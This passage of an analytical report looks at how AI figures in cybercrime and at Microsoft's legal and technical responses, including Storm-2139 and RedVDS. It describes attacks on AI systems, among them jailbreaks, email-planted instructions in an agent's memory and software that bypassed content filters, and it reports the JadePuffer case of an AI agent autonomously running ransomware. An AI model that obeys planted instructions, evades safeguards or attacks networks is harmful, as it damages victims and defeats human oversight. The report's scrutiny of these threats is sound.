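The groups were also small. If they were of similar size, each had about 25 people, so one extra click would raise a group's rate by four percentage points. A few clicks can't explain the gap between 12% and 54%, but the 4.5-fold ratio that SC Media reported is too imprecise to treat as a constant. The experiment also provides little evidence about how many phishing emails get past filters. Virtualization Review notes that the AI-written ones are just as likely to be blocked.

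The study supports the claim that, by late 2024, an AI system could research a stranger and write a tailored email as effective as an expert's without human help. Criminals used to reserve such emails for valuable targets because they took time to write, but now they can send them to anyone. The claim about profit rests on the same reasoning. Microsoft's endnote limits that claim to campaigns "targeting large groups", a condition SC Media left out. Models have improved since 2024, so the experiment may understate what they can do now.

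### Speed, and AI as a target

The main claim of the 2026 edition is that AI has cut parts of an attack "from days to minutes". Coker reports that Microsoft means finding passwords inside a network, moving from one machine to another, and copying data out. Microsoft writes "from days to seconds" on a companion page published the same day, *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026). Both phrases are best read as descriptions of a trend, because a measured interval would not change by a factor of 60 between two pages.

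In a summary for security chiefs, Microsoft (2026) reported a median of under 24 hours between the discovery of a software flaw "in the wild" and a working attack on it. Newly started containers, which are packaged applications running in the cloud, face their first attempted attack after a median of 5.3 hours. A ransomware group called Storm-1175 went from breaking in to deploying its ransomware in as little as 24 hours. Defenders have reason to worry about these times, but Microsoft doesn't compare attackers who used AI with attackers who did not.

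Outsiders can at least check some of the evidence on software flaws. Nearly 40,000 new flaws entered the public CVE catalog in the first half of 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added more than 110 flaws to its public list of those under active attack between November 2025 and May 2026, most of them within a week of disclosure. The rise in the CVE count is partly good news, because researchers and defenders also use AI to find flaws.

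The 2026 edition also treats AI systems as targets. Microsoft (2026) warns on the edition's web page that attackers can make AI execute malicious commands, steal data through it and steal "AI serving capacity", the computing power that runs a model for its users. Large models are expensive to run, and a thief with a customer's credentials can use one or resell access to it while the customer is billed. Security specialists call this LLMjacking. Storm-2139, the network Microsoft sued in 2024, did it as a business. The web page does not estimate how much capacity is stolen.

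There are figures for other attacks on AI. In telemetry from AI systems on Azure, four techniques made up about 90% of the attack activity that Microsoft observed:

- injecting malicious links (52%)
- jailbreaks (16%)
- abusing the tools and agents connected to a model (12%)
- abusing identities and credentials (10%)

These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they show which methods were common on Azure but not how often anyone attacked an AI system.

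Microsoft describes malware known as "s1ngularity" that took over AI command-line tools developers had already installed and used them to search for secrets such as passwords. It leaked about 2,000 secrets and 20,000 files from 225 victims. Microsoft also reports weaknesses in AI agents found by its red team, the staff who test systems by attacking them. An attacker can send an email that plants false instructions in an agent's memory, which can lead the agent to act without asking a person for approval. The red team's findings show that such attacks are possible, but they aren't evidence that attackers have carried them out.

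### JadePuffer

In early July 2026, the cloud-security company Sysdig described a ransomware attack by an AI agent and named the attacker JadePuffer. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for restoring them. The language model scouted the target, stole credentials, moved through the network and destroyed data without a human operator, according to The News International's *Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack* (2026). Cawley (2026) notes in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* that the attack lost the data it had encrypted, so a victim who paid would presumably not have got the files back.

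Accounts differ on how independent the agent was. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack that an agent planned and executed "with no human directing it". *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware* (Muncaster, 2026) presents the "first" as Sysdig's claim. In August, two Sysdig researchers appeared on Microsoft's threat-intelligence podcast. The episode notes, *JADEPUFFER* (N2K CyberWire, 2026), call the attack "one of the first documented cases" and mention "the direction of a threat actor". Most likely a person chose the agent's purpose and started it, and the agent then planned and carried out the attack.

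According to Coker, Microsoft used JadePuffer in the 2026 edition to show that attackers are starting to move to fully autonomous attacks. Sysdig discovered the case, which became public just after the edition's reporting period ended in June, so readers can't tell from the year's statistics whether it was a one-off or the start of a trend. Microsoft adds that it has seen other AI-orchestrated intrusions with elements in common. These consistently began with internet-facing services running software with known flaws, so ordinary patching might have stopped them.

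Laboratory tests had made such an attack look likely. In the spring of 2026, two AI models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack without human help on a simulated company network that nobody was defending. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, independently found that GPT-5.5 could complete the institute's own simulated attack, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Microsoft estimates that models anyone can download are about seven months behind closed models at orchestrating attacks. The gap matters because no company can stop an attacker from using a downloaded model by closing an account.

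Microsoft's 2026 report was more cautious about AI autonomy than its 2025 report, although Microsoft now had a real case of it. The 2026 summary says that the volume of AI-orchestrated activity remains low and that people still direct most complex intrusions to a meaningful degree.

### How intrusions begin

The 2026 figures that look most like a measurable effect of AI are those on how attackers first get in. Coker reports that in a year phishing rose from 7% to 23% of incidents, and the exploitation of public-facing applications, such as websites and login portals, rose from 15% to 24%. Social engineering (tricking people) fell from 15% to 7%. Coker describes this figure as social engineering "overall", but it can't include phishing, which alone made up 23% of incidents.

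The starting percentages conflict with those in the chart for July 2024 to June 2025 that Microsoft published in the previous edition.

| Way in | 2024–25, from the 2025 edition | 2024–25, from the 2026 edition | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 6% | 7% | 23% |
| Other social engineering | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Public-facing applications | 11% | 15% | 24% |

In the 2025 chart, 20% of cases had no identified way in. Leaving those out would raise the old shares to roughly 8%, 13% and 14%, which are closer to the new figures but still don't match them. Coker attributes the new figures to "Microsoft telemetry", while the 2025 chart came from incident-response cases, so the two editions may not have counted the same things. Even within the 2025 edition, Microsoft attributed 28% of breaches to phishing or social engineering on one page, while the chart's two categories for these add up to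 16%.

Some of the tripling in phishing may also reflect a change in how investigators labeled cases. An email that tricks someone into running a command could count as phishing or as another kind of social engineering, and the two categories combined rose only from 22% to 30%.

The link to AI comes from Coker, who writes that the rise in phishing is "likely partly due" to generative AI and that the rise in exploited applications is "likely linked" to attackers' use of AI to find flaws. Coker attributes neither explanation to Microsoft and offers no evidence from the incidents themselves. Both are reasonable guesses, since Microsoft does describe attackers using AI for both purposes. Testing them would require a count of the incidents in which investigators found that AI had written the email or discovered the flaw, and Coker cites none.

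Phishing also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026, the Digital Crimes Unit led an operation against Tycoon2FA, a service that rented out phishing tools to criminals. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that phishing linked to the service then fell by 92%, and that the operation's effects "largely defined" email threats from April to June, the last quarter covered by the 2026 edition of the Digital Defense Report. One takedown can have a large effect on the amount of phishing, although the number of phishing emails sent is a different measure from the share of break-ins that start with one.

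Coker quotes Microsoft as writing of attackers' uses of AI that "none of these represent new attack methods". Microsoft was more worried about the increase in scale and speed. The routes in the table aren't new either, since criminals were sending phishing emails and attacking unpatched websites long before ChatGPT. Microsoft's red team made a similar point about weak control of accounts and permissions, where "most of what we exploit" has "nothing to do with AI". It blamed the old problem of organizations giving people and programs more access than they need and leaving it in place.

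## Lawsuits against AI abuse and the intelligence behind them

Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit (DCU) took Emerald Sleet to court four years before OpenAI closed the group's accounts. Microsoft's *Complaint* (2019) accused two unnamed people behind the North Korean group of breaking into customers' accounts and networks to steal sensitive information. A court order let Microsoft seize 50 of the group's domains, according to the company's timeline of DCU cases. NK News' *Microsoft won a lawsuit against North Korean hackers* (2021) reports that the court awarded no damages. The group was still active when Microsoft and OpenAI found it using language models.

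The DCU had sued Russia's Forest Blizzard even earlier, in August 2016. Microsoft credits its repeated suits with cutting off the group's access to sensitive networks, but the same timeline entry mentions a campaign to disrupt the 2020 Tokyo Olympics, years after the first suit.

Star Blizzard, a Russian group that sends phishing emails to officials and non-governmental organizations, is a more recent example. In autumn 2024, Microsoft seized 66 of its domains in an operation with the US Justice Department. Microsoft announced the seizure in *Protecting democratic institutions from cyber threats*, writing that the group "remains active and is not deterred" by earlier public exposure. On 29 September 2026, Microsoft published a post about how Star Blizzard was refining its phishing and malware delivery.

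A seizure cuts the hackers off from their phishing pages and from computers they have already infected, and they have to set up new domains. But the companies that administer web addresses carry out the order, and those companies have no power over people in Pyongyang or Moscow. A seizure also could not have kept Emerald Sleet off ChatGPT, where the group needed only an account. Microsoft writes that the case against Emerald Sleet "significantly hinders" the group's spying, but it gives no figures for the group's activity before and after.

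### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

The DCU's first lawsuit over harmful AI content began with a stolen API key for the Azure OpenAI Service. In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team found that someone was using a customer's key to make sexualized images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, Microsoft said in May 2025.

According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the defendants ran a business using stolen keys. One program gave users a simple page for requesting images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator. Another passed each request to Microsoft with a stolen key attached, so that it looked like a paying customer's, and saved the resulting images on a computer in Virginia. The software also helped users bypass the content filters. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images, including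 sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* calls the scheme LLMjacking. Microsoft was probably not the only victim. In the complaint, Microsoft alleges that one defendant adapted the relay program to Google's cloud, using what appeared to be stolen Google keys, and that two others had versions for several companies' AI services.

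Microsoft sued in the Eastern District of Virginia on 19 December 2024 and asked the court in February 2025 to let it name four defendants. The case is known by the name of the first, Arian Yadegarnia, who appears to live in Iran. The others appear to live in Hong Kong, the United Kingdom and Vietnam. An alleged provider in Austria and seven alleged users remained unnamed "Does". Microsoft accused three of those users only of using the stolen access, not of making prohibited images.

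Microsoft had also identified a suspect in Illinois, but it dropped its claims against that person to avoid "potential entanglements" if prosecutors brought a criminal case. People facing both civil and criminal cases can refuse to answer questions in the civil one, and the exchange of evidence in a civil suit can interfere with a prosecution. Microsoft dismissed the claims "without prejudice", so it can bring them again. In its announcement, Microsoft said it had found a second American suspect, in Florida, and was preparing to refer suspects to the police in several countries.

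### Old laws for a new kind of theft

All the laws that Microsoft relied on are older than generative AI. The amended complaint makes seven claims:

- The defendants used Azure computers without authorization, in breach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.
- They got past the technical locks on copyrighted software, in breach of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA).
- They supplied others with tools for doing so, which the DMCA also forbids.
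- They put out images that falsely carried Microsoft's trademark.
- They ran a criminal enterprise, under the RICO statute, a law against organized crime that allows triple damages.
- They interfered with Microsoft's computers (trespass to chattels).
- They interfered with Microsoft's contracts with its customers.

In its most inventive claims, Microsoft argues under copyright law that its system of keys is a lock on copyrighted software, and that its filters for harmful content are creative works. If a court agreed, bypassing an AI system's safeguards could in some cases break copyright law, which might worry researchers who test safeguards without permission. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each copyright claim, and damages for that many acts would be $500,000 to $6.25 million per claim.

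The trademark claim depends on a safety feature called Content Credentials, hidden data that Microsoft attaches to its AI images so that people can tell where they came from. The data includes Microsoft's name, so the abusive images carried its trademark. According to Microsoft, the data also helped investigators establish where many of the images had come from.

### What the Storm-2139 lawsuit achieved

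According to Microsoft's complaint, the use of the first stolen keys would have continued beyond September 2024 if the company had not replaced the affected customers' credentials. Microsoft sued in December, after that use had ended. The lawsuit gave it control of a website the network depended on, and then a good deal of information.

After the court unsealed the papers in January 2025, people on the network's channels speculated about who the "John Does" were. Some posted the personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Others, including suspected members, emailed the lawyers to blame one another, and one tip described a relay service with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft says the infighting and tips helped it name defendants. The tips are useful leads, but claims from people trying to shift blame are not reliable evidence on their own.

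Microsoft also presented the reaction as proof of a "powerful deterrent impact". The messages show that the lawsuit alarmed people, but not that it made them stop. In the complaint, Microsoft said the defendants would probably resume if they obtained more keys. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the suit a positive move but was "not sure this will matter in the end".

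As of December 2025, Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) listed no judgment, and none appears to have become public since. The main allegations therefore remain unproved.

### RedVDS

The case against RedVDS shows most clearly how the analysts and the lawyers work together. RedVDS rented virtual Windows computers to criminals for as little as $24 a month, took payment in cryptocurrency and kept no activity logs. Its customers used the computers to send phishing emails, break into mailboxes and divert payments.

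Microsoft's analysts noticed that thousands of attacks came from computers with the same name. *Inside RedVDS* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that legitimate cloud providers give each machine a random name, but the operator of RedVDS, whom Microsoft tracks as Storm-2470, had set up one Windows machine and copied it repeatedly. All the copies ran on a single trial license.

DCU investigators followed the copied license to receipts from RedVDS. They subscribed undercover and traced the cryptocurrency payments, according to Microsoft's *RedVDS and the Invisible Infrastructure of Modern Cybercrime*. The company behind the service claimed a Bahamas address that turned out to be a demolished university building. The license also gave the lawyers grounds to sue, because RedVDS was misusing Microsoft's software.

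In January 2026, Microsoft announced that it had seized two RedVDS domains through a US court. It also filed its first UK civil cybercrime claim, which helped it obtain information about the service's operators and customers. In *Fraud as a service*, Walsh, Mercer and Bugg single out the UK claim as significant. German authorities seized a key server. The DCU also sent notices to the companies hosting the rented computers, and Microsoft says 95% of the machines were offline within a week of the US filing.

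One of the two victims that joined the American suit was H2-Pharma, an Alabama drug company that lost more than $7.3 million. Criminals who had been reading an executive's email posed as a supplier, using a web address with one extra "r", and sent new bank details. The executive tested the account with a 44-cent payment before sending millions. Microsoft describes the theft in detail but doesn't mention AI.

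Other RedVDS customers did use AI. Some wrote phishing emails with ChatGPT or other OpenAI tools because their English was poor. Microsoft also found that customers had used its own Copilot, the writing assistants Grammarly and QuillBot, a video editor and two services that find sales leads. These are ordinary office tools that many honest businesses would also use.

In its announcement of the case, Microsoft (2026) made the more serious claim that it had seen attackers use face-swapping, video manipulation and voice cloning in "hundreds of cases". The technical analysis contains no example of this, and none of the AI tools it lists has voice cloning or face-swapping as its stated purpose. Microsoft later wrote of "hundreds of RedVDS subscribers", which is a count of customers rather than cases. The claim may well be true, but Microsoft has published little that would let an outsider assess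 it.

It is also unclear how much money victims lost. In January 2026, Microsoft put reported US losses since March 2025 at roughly $40 million. Its timeline now lists about $70 million for the same country and starting date. Microsoft doesn't explain the increase, which could come from later victim reports. Its feature article on the case lists more than $66 million in losses worldwide since 2019, a lower figure than the timeline's for the US alone, even though it covers more countries and a longer period. The figures probably date from different times or count different things. None separates losses that involved AI from other losses.

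### RaccoonO365 and Storm-1152

RaccoonO365 sold phishing kits with fake Microsoft sign-in pages, and Microsoft says criminals used them to steal credentials from at least 5,000 customers in 94 countries. Its operators later added an "AI-powered" service for running larger campaigns, though the timeline gives no details of what the AI did. The DCU seized 338 domains in September 2025, and Nigerian police made arrests linked to the service that December.

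Storm-1152, based in Vietnam, sold fake Microsoft accounts and ways to pass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. Microsoft estimates that the group created about 750 million accounts, partly with "AI-assisted techniques". Microsoft says that on 7 December 2023 a New York court let the company seize the group's US-based infrastructure and take the group's websites offline.

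This is one of the few cases with a measured effect. Microsoft reports that sign-up traffic fell by about 60% immediately after the action, and that 60% or more of earlier sign-ups had been abusive. Together, these figures would mean that most of the abusive traffic stopped. On the timeline, Microsoft describes the same result as a 60% cut in fraudulent sign-ups, which would be a smaller success. Neither figure shows how long the effect lasted.

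### Closing accounts and going to court

By July 2026, Microsoft had tagged four cases on the DCU's timeline as "AI abuse", all concerning criminal services. It had also sued several state-linked groups for hacking and phishing, but not for their use of AI. OpenAI closed the accounts of the five groups in the February 2024 report in response to their use of AI.

| Case | Role of AI | Main response | Reported result |
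|---|---|---|---|
| Five state-linked groups | A tool for research, writing and code | OpenAI closed accounts | No court case over AI use |
| Storm-1152 | A tool for creating fake accounts | Microsoft seized websites | Default judgment, August 2024 |
| Storm-2139 | The service that the group stole and resold | Microsoft replaced keys and seized a website | No known judgment |
| RaccoonO365 | An addition to phishing kits | Microsoft seized 338 domains | Arrests in Nigeria |
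| RedVDS | A tool for writing and impersonation | Microsoft seized two domains; German authorities seized a server | Marketplace offline |

The Storm-2139 case is the only one in which the abused service was an AI service. Without the Azure OpenAI Service, that network would have had nothing to steal from Microsoft. RedVDS could have rented out computers without any AI, and its customers could still have hijacked mailboxes and sent false invoices, though their English might have been worse. The "AI abuse" tag is therefore a poor guide to how much a crime depended on AI.

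The choice of response depends more on what the abuser needs. A criminal service needs customers to find it, so losing its website costs it money. Microsoft also tends to have its own legal claim against such services, for example over a pirated license or a misused trademark. A state hacker who asks ChatGPT for a translation has no sales website to take down and has done little that would support a lawsuit. Closing the account is quicker and cheaper than suing, although the hacker can open another or switch to a different model.

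The accounts Storm-2139 used belonged to its victims, so closing them would have been a poor response. Microsoft had to replace the keys and keep the customers' service running. Closing the accounts also would not have revealed who was behind the network, which Microsoft wanted to know and a lawsuit can help establish.

Microsoft can use both responses against the same abuser, but in the RedVDS announcement it doesn't mention any action against the Copilot or ChatGPT accounts that the service's customers used.

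### What a court filing proves

A complaint contains one side's allegations, but lawyers risk penalties for baseless claims, so they have reason to be more careful than a company's publicity department. For example, Microsoft states in the Storm-2139 complaint that it does not know exactly how the defendants got all the keys. In a blog post about the same filing, it wrote that they had used credentials "scraped from public sources". The complaint describes seven alleged users, but in a May 2025 article Microsoft gave the complaint's figure as ten.

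The draft complaint has a stray placeholder, "DATE", in the sentence about how long the scheme lasted. Microsoft also kept the abusive images and prompts out of its filings to keep them from spreading further. That is a good reason, but it means the public can't check the claim that there were "thousands" of images.

A judge's order adds some weight, but less when no defendant has answered. In the Storm-1152 case, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *[Proposed] Order for Default Judgment and Permanent Injunction* records that the three defendants never appeared. The judge reviewed Microsoft's papers, made findings, and signed a draft order of the kind the winning side normally writes. Many of the findings are only that there is "good cause to believe" something. The order refers to "bots" but never to AI, so the court did not find that Storm-1152 abused AI.

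This is the usual pattern. The defendants also filed no opposition in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-8*, an earlier botnet case available on Justia. A judgment entered without opposition is much weaker evidence of what happened than a finding a judge or jury reached after hearing the defendants' side.

Defendants occasionally appear in court. In 2021, Google sued two alleged operators of a Russian botnet, a network of hijacked computers. SDNY Blog reports that they got a first default set aside after arguing that they had never received the court papers and had a good defense. But the judge later found that they had made "a willful attempt to defraud the Court", according to King & Spalding's *Southern District of New York Issues Terminating Sanctions*, an account by Google's lawyers. As a penalty, the judge decided the case against them without a trial on whether they had run the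 botnet.

Criminal cases can provide stronger evidence. The DCU seized the domains of Fake ONNX, a phishing service, in 2024, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group behind it to two to three years in prison. Microsoft lists no conviction in any of the four cases it tags as AI abuse.
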